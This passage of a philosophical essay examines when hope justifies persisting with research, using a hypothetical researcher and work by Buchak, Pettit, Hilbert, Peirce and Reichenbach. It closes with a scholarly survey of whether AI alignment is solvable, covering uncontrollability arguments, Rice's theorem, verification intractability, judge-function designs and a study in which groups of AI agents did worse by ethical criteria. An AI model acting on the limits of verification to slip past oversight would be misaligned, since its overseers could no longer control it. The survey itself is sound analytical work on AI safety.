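So Mary should plan to stay with Andy whatever the report finds. But if it finds him guilty, the partnership will be worth only about 5.9 to her, and she will prefer Bob. To carry out the plan that looked best at the start, she has to stay with Andy anyway. Buchak thinks this can be rational because the report might be misleading, in which case Mary's commitment keeps her from leaving a partnership that would have gone well.

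Unlike Morton and Paul's gritty student, Mary lowers her confidence as soon as the evidence comes in, but she still acts as she planned. Buchak allows that Mary's later view is the better one for judging how likely Andy is to be innocent, but thinks Mary may rationally act on either her earlier or her later preference. Acting on the earlier one will turn out better if the report is misleading and worse if it isn't. This will not persuade someone who thinks people should simply maximise expected utility. On that theory the conflict doesn't arise, because free information can never make a person's plans worse.

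Buchak's argument doesn't help Clara much, because it requires a person to start out fairly confident and to expect any evidence against her belief to be inconclusive. Clara's initial credence is only 0.5, so her first year has a 5% chance of success. With Mary's risk function, that year would be worth −10 + 0.05² × 1,000 = −7.5, so she wouldn't begin the project, let alone commit to it. She also can't easily combine Buchak's argument with Rioux's, because Rioux's hopeful person is risk-inclined and Mary has to be risk-avoidant. Commitment might suit a researcher who is already 90% sure that a method works and expects some of her experiments to fail by chance.

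Morton and Paul object that people often can't foresee what a long project will demand of them, so they can't take all the risks into account when they commit. They add that someone who refuses to look at evidence of failure can't learn how to improve. Buchak's account does allow people to examine evidence for other purposes, so a committed researcher could study a failed experiment to choose a better method. Buchak also says that people should break a commitment if they find conclusive evidence against it. They may also have reason to break it if they learn something they hadn't expected, or if their original grounds turn out to be bad.

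These calculations leave out the years Clara has already spent because she can't get them back. Buchak mentions Thomas Kelly's argument that it can still be rational to continue so that one's earlier efforts won't have been in vain. If Clara cares about this, a solution is worth somewhat more to her, though it is no more likely and is worth no more to anyone else.

### Can hope or belief improve the odds?

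Pettit is more interested in what hope does for people who are losing heart. He compares it to taking precautions. If a builder quotes $100,000 for work on a house, a sensible owner might plan as though it would cost $110,000. She doesn't have to believe the higher figure to use it to protect herself from an overrun and avoid changing her plans every time the price of materials changes.

On Pettit's account, a person who hopes in this way acts as though the outcome she wants will happen, or has a good chance of happening. This protects her from despair when she thinks the outcome is unlikely, and steadies her when her estimate of its chances keeps changing. He calls this attitude "cognitive resolve" and says it involves no self-deception, because she can openly admit that she is setting her actual estimate aside for practical reasons.

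Pettit gives the example of a venture with a 10% chance of success. Many people would find those odds so depressing that they would try less hard, which would lower their chances further. With hope, he says, they can give success "the 10 percent chance it really has". So hope can be useful just by preventing people from wasting the chance they already have.

Hope may also help Clara learn from her failures. Suppose, as before, that without hope a year's work on a solvable problem would have only a 5% chance of success. After ten failed years, her credence that the problem is solvable should then be about 0.37 instead of 0.26, because she would have tested it less thoroughly. She would therefore have learned less from those years about whether to continue.

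Pettit's resolve is riskier when Clara has to decide whether to go on, because if she acts as though success were likely *then*, she will never stop. Pettit also says that a hopeful person may refuse to hear all the evidence against success, in case her hope doesn't survive it. This may be good for someone enduring an illness, who can't choose to do something else, but it would be a poor policy for a researcher, whose funders and students may depend on her to notice that the project has failed.

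William James's climber needs belief as well as resolve, because believing that he can leap the chasm helps him jump further. His belief therefore provides some of its own evidence, but it is reasonable only if it makes a safe landing likely enough. If confidence raises his chance from 30% to 60%, he has an excellent reason to want it, but he would still be overconfident if he felt sure of landing safely. If confidence raises his chance to 95%, his belief would be reasonable once he had it.

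Research is unlikely to be like the second case, because confidence could at most improve Clara's chance of finding a solution that already exists. If it raised that chance from 10% to 12% a year, her overall chance of success in the first year would go from 5% to 6%. That might make the year more worthwhile, but 6% is still far too low to justify believing that she will succeed. Morton and Paul also doubt that self-fulfilling beliefs often explain perseverance, since believing in success is rarely enough to produce it. They warn that an overconfident person may not see how much more practice or effort she needs.

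Some psychological evidence suggests that perseverance helps people succeed, although it mostly concerns grit rather than hope. Morton and Paul cite research by Angela Duckworth and others in which people with high grit scores were more likely to complete initial training at the West Point military academy and did better in the National Spelling Bee. They also cite a meta-analysis by Credé, Tynan and Harms (2017) that gives reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker studied confidence more directly and found that men's usual advantage on a spatial reasoning test disappeared when everyone had to answer every question, which suggests that some of the women had been giving up on questions they could have answered.

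These results don't transfer easily to Clara's problem. Cadets know that people finish the training, and every question on a spatial reasoning test has an answer, so giving up early is usually a mistake. A researcher who persists in the same way on a problem that may have no solution could waste a career.

### Choosing when to stop

Clara should stop when the next stretch of work is worth less than the best alternative. This rule is hard to apply honestly after twenty years. She could always tell herself that one more year would make little difference, and at first she would be right. In her twenty-second year she expects to lose only about 0.1. But if she keeps reasoning this way for another nine years, she will be losing about 6 a year.

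Choosing a stopping point before she starts would help Clara. She could plan on about twenty years if she has no better use for her time, or about six if the alternative project is available. She should also write down which results would justify an extension, since a researcher who wants to continue can describe almost anything as progress. Buchak explains that public vows are useful because they make a commitment harder to break. Clara could use the same device to commit herself to stopping, by telling her funder that she will stop on a certain date unless she has obtained one of the results on her list.

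She only needs to review the project occasionally, say every five years. At the twenty-year review, five more years would have an expected gain of about 44 and an expected cost of about 49, so she would stop. This is a year earlier than ideal, but the extra year would have gained her less than 1 after costs. Between reviews, she can work with as much of Pettit's resolve as she finds useful. At each review, she should use her real credence and preferably have someone with no stake in the answer check it.

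Clara should reconsider at once, without waiting for the next review, if someone publishes a convincing proof that the problem has no solution or if a much better project becomes available. A new technique could also give her reason to return to a problem she had been right to leave, even if she thought it no more likely to be solvable. If the technique doubled her chance of solving the problem each year, assuming it is solvable, then even after twenty-one failures another year would have an expected gain of about 20, twice its cost.

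People who would lose more by failing may need to stop sooner. Morton and Paul describe a low-income student who stays in a class that is going badly. If he fails it, he could lose his funding and have to leave college, whereas a richer student might only have to repeat the class. They suggest that people in his position should perhaps remain as sensitive to bad news after committing as they were before. For similar reasons, a researcher with one year left on her contract should probably review her project more often than a tenured professor, even if they agree about the odds of success.

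Clara can stop working on the problem without giving up hope. After twenty-one years, she still thinks there is about a 10% chance that it is solvable, and she may want a solution as much as ever, so she can reasonably hope that somebody else will find one. If she publishes a clear account of what she tried, that person can avoid repeating it.

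## Must a researcher believe that a question has an answer before pursuing it?

Clara started with a credence of 0.5 that her problem was solvable, so she began work without believing that it was. Mathematicians have sometimes claimed to start with much more confidence.

### Hilbert's conviction

David Hilbert (1900) said in *Mathematical Problems* that mathematicians can settle every definite mathematical problem, either by answering it or by proving that it can't be solved in the way intended. He thought every mathematician shared this conviction, though he admitted that nobody had proved it. One of his examples was the question of whether the Euler-Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, is irrational. Mathematicians felt helpless when they tried to answer it, but Hilbert was sure that a finite number of logical steps would settle it.

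Hilbert's main evidence came from old problems that mathematicians had eventually proved impossible. People had tried for centuries to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Others had tried to prove Euclid's axiom of parallels from his other axioms, or to find a formula like the quadratic formula for fifth-degree equations. Hilbert called these proofs fully satisfactory solutions, although not of the kind people had been looking for.

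So someone could share Hilbert's conviction and still doubt that her problem is solvable in the sense that matters to her. She might be certain that mathematicians will one day settle whether a formula exists, but have a credence of only 0.2 that it does. The conviction also doesn't imply that they will settle it soon. Hilbert said that a good problem should be difficult but not completely inaccessible, "lest it mock at our efforts", so he presumably didn't think that every problem people could settle in principle was worth their time.

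The record of settled problems is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only the problems that someone has settled. Hilbert mentioned at the start of his lecture that each age solves some problems and casts others aside as profitless. Nobody knows how many of the discarded problems had answers.

Hilbert held on to his conviction. According to Gray, he ended a lecture published in 1931 with the words "We must know, We shall know". Kurt Gödel had presented his incompleteness theorem in the same city the day before Hilbert gave the lecture. Roughly, Gödel showed that if a consistent list of axioms is strong enough for basic arithmetic, and a computer could generate the list, then there are statements about numbers that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. The theorem doesn't show that any particular problem is beyond mathematicians, since they can always look for further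 axioms.

The first problem in Hilbert's lecture shows how hard it can be to say whether a problem is settled. The problem is whether there is an infinite set of real numbers that is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen later showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove that such a set exists. One could call that a proof of impossibility and say that Hilbert was right. But some mathematicians still hope to get a yes or no from new axioms.

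### Kant on duty

Hilbert valued his conviction partly because it gave mathematicians a powerful incentive to work. In *On the Common Saying* (1793), Immanuel Kant argued that people can have a duty to pursue an end even if they aren't sure they can achieve it, and that the duty stands until someone shows that the end is impossible. He was writing about the moral improvement of the human race, and an editor's note to a translation of the essay says that he needs to show only that this is "not impossible". In a later essay, Kant looked for evidence that people were improving, but the duty didn't depend on his finding any.

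This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to give up. If Clara had such a duty, twenty-one years of failure wouldn't release her from it, because they wouldn't show that her problem was unsolvable.

Kant also held that people have a duty to do only what they can do. If Clara had a duty to *solve* the problem, she should doubt that duty as much as she doubts that anyone can solve it. It would be odd for her to infer from the duty that a solution exists. A duty to *try* avoids this difficulty, because she can certainly try.

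But a duty to try doesn't determine how hard a researcher should try, or what else she may neglect. A doctor with a duty to relieve suffering could look for a cure for one disease or a better treatment for another. Nobody has shown either to be impossible, so Kant's test doesn't help her choose. Most researchers also have no duty to work on a particular problem. Kant's argument is a good reply to the claim that there is no point in trying until we know success is possible, but it isn't a reason to prefer one unsolved problem to another.

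### Peirce's hope

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce was at first about as confident as Hilbert. In an 1878 passage that Klemick quotes in *Of Hopes and Hinges*, he called it "unphilosophical" to suppose that enough investigation would fail to answer a clear question. This is hard to accept for a question like how many times Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945, an example Klemick borrows. There is surely a correct number, but the evidence for it has almost certainly gone.

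Peirce later asked only for hope. When people investigate a question, he said, they hope it has an answer they could find, since otherwise they wouldn't take the trouble. They don't need to hope this about every question, and they may not be very confident about their own. Atkin's *Intellectual hope as convenient friction* discusses readings of Peirce's account of truth as an intellectual hope.

Peirce was careful not to turn the hope into a belief. He wrote that he might need to have $500 in the bank because he had written cheques for that amount, but he had never found that the need affected his balance. Similarly, a researcher's work may be wasted unless her problem has a solution, but this is no evidence that it has one.

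Peirce compared the inquirer to a whist player with three cards left who can save the last important trick only if the other players hold certain cards, and so plays as though they do. Similarly, a general who must capture a position or see his country ruined has to plan on the assumption that it can be captured.

Andrew Howat thinks we can defend Peirce better by treating his basic assumption about truth and inquiry as a "hinge proposition". Wittgenstein used the image of a hinge for claims that we can't support with anything more certain, but can't doubt without doubting nearly everything else. Klemick replies that people often doubt whether their own questions have answers and calmly carry on investigating. A researcher working on a problem she thinks is 80% likely to be unsolvable is a clear example.

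Klemick does think the much more general claim that people can discover *some* truths is special. Nobody could find evidence against it, because the evidence would itself be a truth that somebody had discovered. And if people stopped acting on it, they would have no basis for judging any action reasonable. This seems right, but it doesn't apply to hopes about particular problems, because a researcher can easily find evidence that her own problem has no solution.

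Klemick also asks why the general may act on his hope when a lottery player shouldn't spend her winnings before the draw. Klemick answers that the general can't succeed unless he plans as if success were possible, whereas putting a deposit on a mansion does nothing to help the player win. Saving a country also matters much more than owning a mansion.

These differences matter, but so does what each person stands to lose. If the general's country will be ruined anyway, he loses little by attacking. If he could retreat and defend the capital instead, he needs to know how likely the attack is to succeed, however much he cares about his country. Klemick adds in a footnote that the whist player may rely on her assumption when choosing a card, but not when deciding whether to bet on the hand. Similarly, as we saw, a researcher can assume that her problem is solvable when choosing a method, but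 not when choosing a project.

### Reichenbach's wager

Hans Reichenbach used similar reasoning to defend induction, which means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. David Hume had argued that nobody can show induction to be reliable without circular reasoning. Induction has worked well so far, but inferring from this that it will keep working uses induction again.

Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, accepted this argument but thought that Hume had asked for too much. He imagined a physician who tells a gravely ill man that an operation may not save him, but nothing else will. The man would have good reason to have the operation, even without proof that it would work.

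Reichenbach understood induction as a way of finding stable frequencies. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, gives an example in which 1,000 people eat death cap mushrooms and 800 die. Using induction, we then assume that about 80% of the people who eat them in future will die too, and we revise the figure as more cases come in. If the frequency eventually settles near some value, this procedure is bound to get close to that value and stay there. Otherwise, there is no such value for any method to find.

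| | Frequencies settle down | Frequencies never settle down |
|---|---|---|
| Use induction | Finds them eventually | Fails |
| Use another method | May or may not find them | Fails |
| Make no predictions | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |

Shaffer (2017), in *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, draws up a similar table and points out that we can choose from it without knowing how likely each column is, because induction is never worse than the alternatives and is better if frequencies converge. Decision theorists say that such an option *dominates* the others.

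Reichenbach told Bertrand Russell in a letter of 1949 that his argument didn't require any belief in success. A person who uses induction makes the best bet available to her. He knew that most people believe in induction, and he saw no reason to talk them out of it, because some might not act without the belief. One eminent scientist had told him that he found his theories because he was convinced of the harmony of nature. Reichenbach thought that such convictions, though nobody could justify them, could help people make discoveries. Perhaps Hilbert's conviction helped mathematicians in the same way.

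### When trying has a cost

Reichenbach also compared us to a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea. He should cast his net, because otherwise he is certain to catch nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* quotes Marc Lange's reply that this argument "presumes that there is no cost to trying".

The argument from dominance fails because research takes time and money. In the earlier example, a solution was worth 1,000, and a year's work on a solvable problem had a 10% chance of finding it. The next table shows what the researcher can expect from each choice.

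| Choice | Problem is solvable | Problem is unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Work on it, if work were free | 100 | 0 |
| Work on it at a cost of 10 | 90 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Take the other project | 25 | 25 |

If working on the problem subtracted nothing from her payoff, it would dominate doing nothing, and she could ignore her credence that the problem is solvable. Once the work subtracts 10, she does worse than if she had done nothing when the problem is unsolvable. She then has to consider how likely that is, so she needs to use expected value again. The other project makes working on the unsolved problem even harder to justify.

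Shaffer's second defence of Reichenbach does even worse here. It relies on the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. A researcher following this rule would never work on a problem that might be unsolvable, even if she were 99% sure that it could be solved.

Reichenbach's patient may also have something to lose. If he could live comfortably for two years without the operation, he would want to know the odds before agreeing to it, even if it were the only possible cure.

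Briesen describes a drawback of induction even for someone who cares only about having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. If nature has no regularities to find, a person who keeps using induction will form false beliefs that they could have avoided by suspending judgement. Briesen thinks the only reply may be that people have to make predictions in order to survive. This is a good defence of induction in general, but not of research on a particular unsolved problem, which people can survive without.

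### When there are rival methods

Reichenbach's argument also depends on the claim that induction will succeed if any method does. Briesen objects that this is false as it stands. Even if the frequency of deaths among people who eat death caps never stabilized, a soothsayer might still correctly predict whether the next person to eat one would die. Reichenbach answered that we could then use induction to discover the soothsayer's record of success. But as Briesen notes, this is a reason to use induction on people who make predictions, and it isn't yet clear why we should also use it on mushrooms. Briesen thinks philosophers can repair the argument with a good deal more work.

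Also, many other rules give different answers from induction at first but the same answers in the long run. They all share its guarantee, so we can't use the guarantee to decide which rule to follow after ten observations or a thousand.

A method that is guaranteed to succeed if any method can may still be of little use to a researcher. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove a conjecture from a given list of axioms. She could write a program that checks every possible string of symbols, shortest first, to see whether it is a proof. If there is a proof, the program will eventually find it, but this might take longer than the age of the universe, even for a fairly short proof. She would do better to try an idea that may well fail but that she could finish testing this year.

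*Going For Broke* (2010) compares Reichenbach's argument with desperate tactics in games. A bridge player has good evidence that the missing king is on her left, but she can make her contract only if it is on her right, so she plays as if it were there. This shows that acting on an assumption can be reasonable even when the evidence is against it. But in some forms of bridge, falling two tricks short is worse than falling one short, so she may do better to play safe and accept a small defeat.

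In ice hockey, a team that is losing by one goal near the end of a game may replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes the team more likely to score, but also much more likely to concede. The tactic makes sense in the last minute, since losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one, but it would be a bad choice in the middle of the game, when the team still has time to score in safer ways.

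Researchers are seldom so short of time that a long shot is their only option. Someone who says "this approach probably won't work, but nothing else will" makes two claims, and the second also needs evidence. She may not have looked hard for other approaches. Even if she is right, she may have other problems she could work on instead.

### Pursuing an idea without accepting it

Accepting a scientific theory as true is likewise different from judging it worth working on. A biologist might doubt a new hypothesis but spend six months testing it because the test is cheap and a positive result would change her field. She might also be sure that an old theory is true and see no point in studying it further. To judge whether a theory is worth pursuing, she needs to consider how likely it is to be true, what she could learn from the work, and how much time and money it would take.

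A researcher who pursues a hypothesis aims to find out whether it is true, and she can have that aim without believing either answer. In *Inquiring About the Future*, Vazard (2024) connects this aim with hope, proposing that someone who becomes hopeful about an outcome also starts to inquire whether it will come about. She wants the outcome and wants to know whether she will get it. On this view, she has to keep up this inquiring attitude to remain rationally hopeful.

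This requirement may be too strict for some hopes. Someone who hopes that a dead friend didn't suffer might reasonably prefer not to ask. Vazard could perhaps say that this person hopes without being *hopeful*. But the requirement seems right for researchers. If a researcher said she was hopeful about solving a problem but didn't care whether it had a solution, we would wonder what she was hoping for.

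A researcher may hope to solve a problem and also want to find out whether it has a solution. If she proves that it has none, she will have achieved only the second aim.

### Hilbert's tenth problem

This happened with Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns equations made up of unknowns, their powers and whole-number coefficients. Some of these equations have solutions in whole numbers. For example, *x*² + *y*² = 25 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 4. Others have none, such as 4*x* − 2*y* = 1, where the left side is always even. Hilbert asked for a procedure that would determine, in a finite number of steps, whether any given equation of this kind has a solution in whole numbers, positive or negative.

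One can look for a whole-number solution to an equation by trying all the small numbers, then larger ones, and so on. If a solution exists, this search will eventually find it. If none exists, the search will go on for ever without reaching a point at which it is safe to stop. For a long time nobody knew whether *x*³ + *y*³ + *z*³ = 33 had a solution. Andrew Booker found one by computer in 2019. Each of its three numbers has sixteen digits, so a search that stopped at ten digits would have missed it.

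Hilbert wanted something better than this search. When he set the problem, mathematicians had no exact definition of a procedure. They could have recognised a procedure that worked, but they could not have proved that none existed without saying precisely what they were ruling out. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied definitions in 1936. Turing also showed that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop.

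In 1961, Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson published a proof that one can turn any program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. But some of their equations had unknowns as exponents, as in 2ˣ, which Hilbert's problem doesn't allow. Robinson had already worked out what kind of ordinary equation would eliminate these exponents, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich found one, using the Fibonacci numbers. The algorithm Hilbert wanted would therefore also determine which programs stop. Turing had shown that no algorithm can do that, so Hilbert's doesn't exist.

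The result also limits what Hilbert could have meant by saying that mathematicians can settle every problem. Suppose a computer could generate a list of axioms that proved only truths and settled every equation of this kind. Then anyone could settle an equation by checking all the possible proofs in turn until one settled it. That would be an algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem, so there can be no such list. Whatever axioms mathematicians choose, some equation will have no solution even though the axioms can't prove that it has none. Mathematicians might still settle that equation by adding a new axiom, but no single method can settle every equation.

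### When is a negative answer a success?

The 1970 proof that Hilbert's algorithm doesn't exist disappointed anyone who had hoped for one, but the people who settled the problem hadn't needed to believe that it existed. Around 1950, Davis had conjectured a much more general claim, which implied that there was no such algorithm. Robinson later recalled that every year, when she blew out the candles on her birthday cake, she wished that someone would solve the tenth problem. It didn't have to be her, but she felt she couldn't bear to die without knowing the answer.

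The research succeeded completely by Hilbert's own standard, and mathematicians also learned from it where it was still worth looking. Matiyasevich's theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all the equations, but not algorithms for particular kinds. Equations with only one unknown, for instance, are easy. If the equation has a constant term, any whole-number solution must divide it, so there are only a few numbers to check.

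Hilbert gave an example from physics in which a failed search led to something more useful. After people tried in vain to build a perpetual-motion machine, scientists asked what must be true of the forces of nature if such a machine is impossible. This led them to the law of conservation of energy. Research can also produce useful results before anyone settles the original question. Ernst Kummer invented ideal numbers while working on Fermat's claim that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. By 1900 his idea was already central to number theory, although nobody proved Fermat's claim in full until the 1990s.

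Negative answers are worth less to people who need a practical solution. A proof that no drug of a certain type could cure a disease would save other medical researchers a lot of work, but the patients would still be ill. In the researcher's case, suppose that a year's work has a 10% chance of proving the problem unsolvable if it is unsolvable. At her credence of 0.2, she should prefer the problem to the other project only if such a proof is worth more than about 190, nearly a fifth as much as a solution.

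A researcher can count on a negative answer to make her work worthwhile only if she has a realistic chance of proving that no solution exists. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a task is impossible because they can define exactly what would count as doing it. In many other fields, nobody can define the possible solutions so precisely, and years of failure may leave researchers with neither a solution nor a good reason to think that there isn't one. A researcher in one of those fields shouldn't rely on a negative answer to justify her work.

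## Is AI alignment known to be solvable or unsolvable?

Some researchers say that AI alignment is solvable in principle, while others say they have proved that it isn't. They disagree partly because there is no agreed definition of solving alignment. By contrast, mathematicians could settle Hilbert's tenth problem once they had an exact definition of the procedure he wanted. The dispute over alignment matters for hope because a researcher can't reasonably hope for a solution once her evidence has ruled it out.

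### Has anyone shown that it is solvable?

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, complained that AI safety researchers assume people can control highly capable machines, although nobody has rigorously shown it. He defined the "control problem" as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. He knew of no proof that this is possible even in principle. He also pointed out that computer scientists usually check that a problem doesn't belong to an unsolvable class before they commit many resources to it.

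Nobody seems to have supplied the missing proof since. But researchers can work on a problem without assuming that it is solvable, and sometimes, as with Hilbert's tenth problem, they find out by working on it. Yampolskiy's advice is good when a quick check is available, but nobody has one for alignment.

Yampolskiy also argues that the control problem is unsolvable, though he says in the same paper that we don't know with any confidence whether it can be solved. His negative conclusion concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He also requires complete safety, because he thinks partial safety isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. At the other extreme, he accepts that people can fully verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses. He leaves the cases in between for later work.

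His formal argument proves less than his conclusion suggests. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) explain that it rules out only perfect *explicit* control, in which an AI takes every order literally, and that it relies on self-referential paradoxes. One example is an order to disobey that very order, which is impossible to carry out. They add that the same proof would apply to humans, and even to a person's control over herself. They leave it to further research whether people could control an AI that works out what they mean.

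Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, who distinguished between calling something impossible because you have a proof from stated axioms and calling it impossible because you can't see how to do it. Yudkowsky thought that calling safe AI theoretically impossible was a very strong claim, because it covers every possible design for a mind and a single counterexample would refute it. He thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would solve it in time.

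Claims that alignment is solvable can be just as vague. In *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, Remmelt Ellen (2025) asked people who say this to explain each of their terms. He had usually seen researchers assert it in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy. They might say that humans can align with other humans, that language models already do much of what people want, or that engineers have solved other problems that once seemed impossible.

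These analogies are weak evidence that alignment is solvable. Humans can usually cooperate, perhaps because they have similar abilities and needs, but an advanced AI might share neither. Today's language models may be easier to align than more capable successors. Engineers did learn to build flying machines, but they also tried to build perpetual-motion machines, which are impossible.

"In principle" could mean that an aligned AI is logically possible, that the laws of physics allow one, or that people could build one from where they are now. A researcher deciding whether to spend ten years on the problem needs to know whether it is solvable in the last sense. "Alignment" is ambiguous too. Ellen requires, at a minimum, that people control an AI's components as they change over time, so that the chance of its *not* causing human extinction stays above a high level that people can guarantee.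 An AI that never harmed anyone would fail this test if nobody could have guaranteed its safety. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets a less demanding standard. People need to build superintelligent agents that don't go rogue and get substantial benefits from them, but don't necessarily need to control them forever. Someone could consistently think that Carlsmith's problem is solvable and Ellen's is not.

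### No test works for every program

The main impossibility argument, like the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can tell which programs eventually stop. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether an AI system would ever send a certain forbidden message. For any program, we could build an AI system that runs the program and sends the message only if the program stops. By checking whether this system would ever send the message, the procedure would tell us whether the program stops, which no algorithm can do for every program.

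In 1953, H. G. Rice published a general version of this result. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. If alignment is such a property, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible AI system whether it is aligned.

Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for *all* programs, but some programs are easy to judge. A program that ignores its input and always prints "hello" will never send the forbidden message. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* overlooks this distinction when it uses theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably. Even if people can't predict everything a system does, they may be able to prove that it has the properties they care about. For example, a program on a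 computer with no network connection can't send an email, even if nobody can predict what else it will do.

Real computers have finite memory, so Turing's result doesn't strictly apply to them. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) accepts this for deployed language models, which work with a limited amount of text and finite numerical precision. For a finite system, there is always a procedure that gives the right answer, but it may be too slow to use. If a system takes 100 bits of input, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years.

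Cleverer methods can avoid checking every input, but verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is still NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can verify these properties for every such network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly concludes that the safety of fixed, finite systems is decidable but, in the worst case, intractable.

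According to Agarwal, a method for verifying alignment can have any two of three properties, but not all three. It is *sound* if it never approves a misaligned system, *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one, and *tractable* if it finishes in polynomial time. For example, a method that approves every system is complete and tractable but not sound.

This is less discouraging for a developer than it sounds, because she doesn't need a complete method. She has to verify only the system she wants to use, so she can reject any design her method can't handle, even if some of those designs are aligned. Agarwal describes methods that give up completeness as covering only a limited range of inputs, but some simple guarantees cover every input. For example, if a program's last step replaces any number above 1 with 1 and any number below 0 with 0, inspecting that step is enough to prove that the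 output will always lie between 0 and 1.

Agarwal also argues that no finite set of tests can certify behaviour on infinitely many inputs. In the paper's example, a system outputs 1 for inputs above some cut-off and 0 for the rest, and it counts as aligned if the cut-off is at most 0.05. Systems with cut-offs of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so someone who never tests that range can't tell them apart. But someone who could read the code could look up the cut-off. The argument therefore applies to testing a system's behaviour, but not to proofs that use the code, which can cover infinitely many inputs at once.

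To illustrate the limits, Agarwal trained a small network with 32 hidden units to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. It did so at 95% of the points on a grid. A fast, sound verification method could certify regions covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. Agarwal treats this as confirmation that a method can't have all three virtues, but the experiment mainly shows the weakness of one fast method. The 32 units can divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear on each, so a slower method could easily determine exactly where the output is at least 0.5.

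### Building a system that people can verify

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem, but their main idea is that engineers can choose which programs to build instead of having to verify arbitrary ones. They propose starting with a finite set of components that provably have a desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. Engineers could construct infinitely many systems this way, each with its own proof.

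Their simplest example is the property of always stopping. One layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, and so does any finite stack of layers. Every such network therefore stops, whatever its weights.

Melo and colleagues get from stopping to alignment by assuming a *judge function*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. The finished system runs the network, passes its output to the judge, and releases it only if the judge accepts it. Otherwise the system releases a standard output that the judge is known to accept. The judge therefore accepts the system's output on every input, even if nobody understands the network.

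The construction is valid, but most of the difficulty lies in writing the judge, the program that recognises unacceptable outputs. Nobody knows how to write one that catches every unacceptable output from an AI that gives medical advice or writes software. The system could also be safe but useless if the judge rejected nearly everything and users kept getting the standard output. Melo and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

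They also point out that the guarantee can fail when a developer runs a language model in a loop as an agent. The judge may have approved each output separately without considering their combined effect, and the loop may never end. Limiting the number of steps would ensure that the agent stops. Its alignment would then be decidable, given a suitable judge, but the agent might still be misaligned, and finding out might take too long.

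Systems with provable properties exist, and people know how to build some of them. Nobody has shown that they can build one that is also as capable as the AI systems people want to use and whose judge captures what its developers intend.

### Großmann's three claims

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) combines these technical limits with two broader objections. He claims that alignment isn't well defined, that people can't guarantee it in open-ended use even where they can define it, and that even aligned systems could do serious harm together.

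He objects to the definition because human values conflict, are hard to infer from behaviour and change over time, partly because of AI. If widespread use of AI made people more willing to let it act on its own, they might later approve of behaviour they would once have called misaligned. He also warns against judging alignment by results. If an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, people at the time might reasonably have called that aligned behaviour. If transformers later caused great harm, this wouldn't show they had been wrong about the AI.

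This is a strong objection to a single permanent standard of "human values". It is weaker if the standard is what the people responsible for an AI intend, since they can state many of their intentions in advance. A company can tell an agent not to leave a test environment or delete files without permission. Other intentions are vague, though, and people may not know what they want in a situation they have never considered. Großmann discusses the proposal that a fair process should choose the principles for AI to follow. He finds it more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says people would have to agree on what makes a process fair.

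For his second claim, Großmann cites Agarwal and several related results. He says that these are worst-case results and don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. He also grants that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. His argument therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in his title, that nobody can expect a *general guarantee* of alignment. An AI could behave as intended throughout its use even if nobody could have guaranteed that it would.

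Großmann replies that being nearly always aligned may not be good enough, because rare failures add up. Suppose each use of a system has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. After a billion uses, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. To keep it below 1%, the risk per use would have to be about one in 100 billion. Developers couldn't establish this by testing alone, because even 95% confidence would require about 300 billion realistic tests with no failures.

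Whether this makes alignment unsolvable depends on what the failures are like. People already accept many small failures from software and can design systems so that one mistake is unlikely to cause a disaster. The calculation is most worrying for systems that could do irreversible damage in a single use.

Großmann's third claim is that solving alignment would not be enough to keep society safe. He cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which groups of AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse by ethical criteria. He notes that neither this study nor the others he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Even if he is right, his claim reduces the value of a solution, not the probability that one exists.

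The other results bear on different senses of "solvable":

| | Is there a design for an aligned system? | Could people find one? | Could they find one in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Leaves this open | Rules out a test that works for every design | Leaves this open |
| Difficulty of verifying neural networks | Leaves this open | Leaves this open | Could make checking a design too slow |
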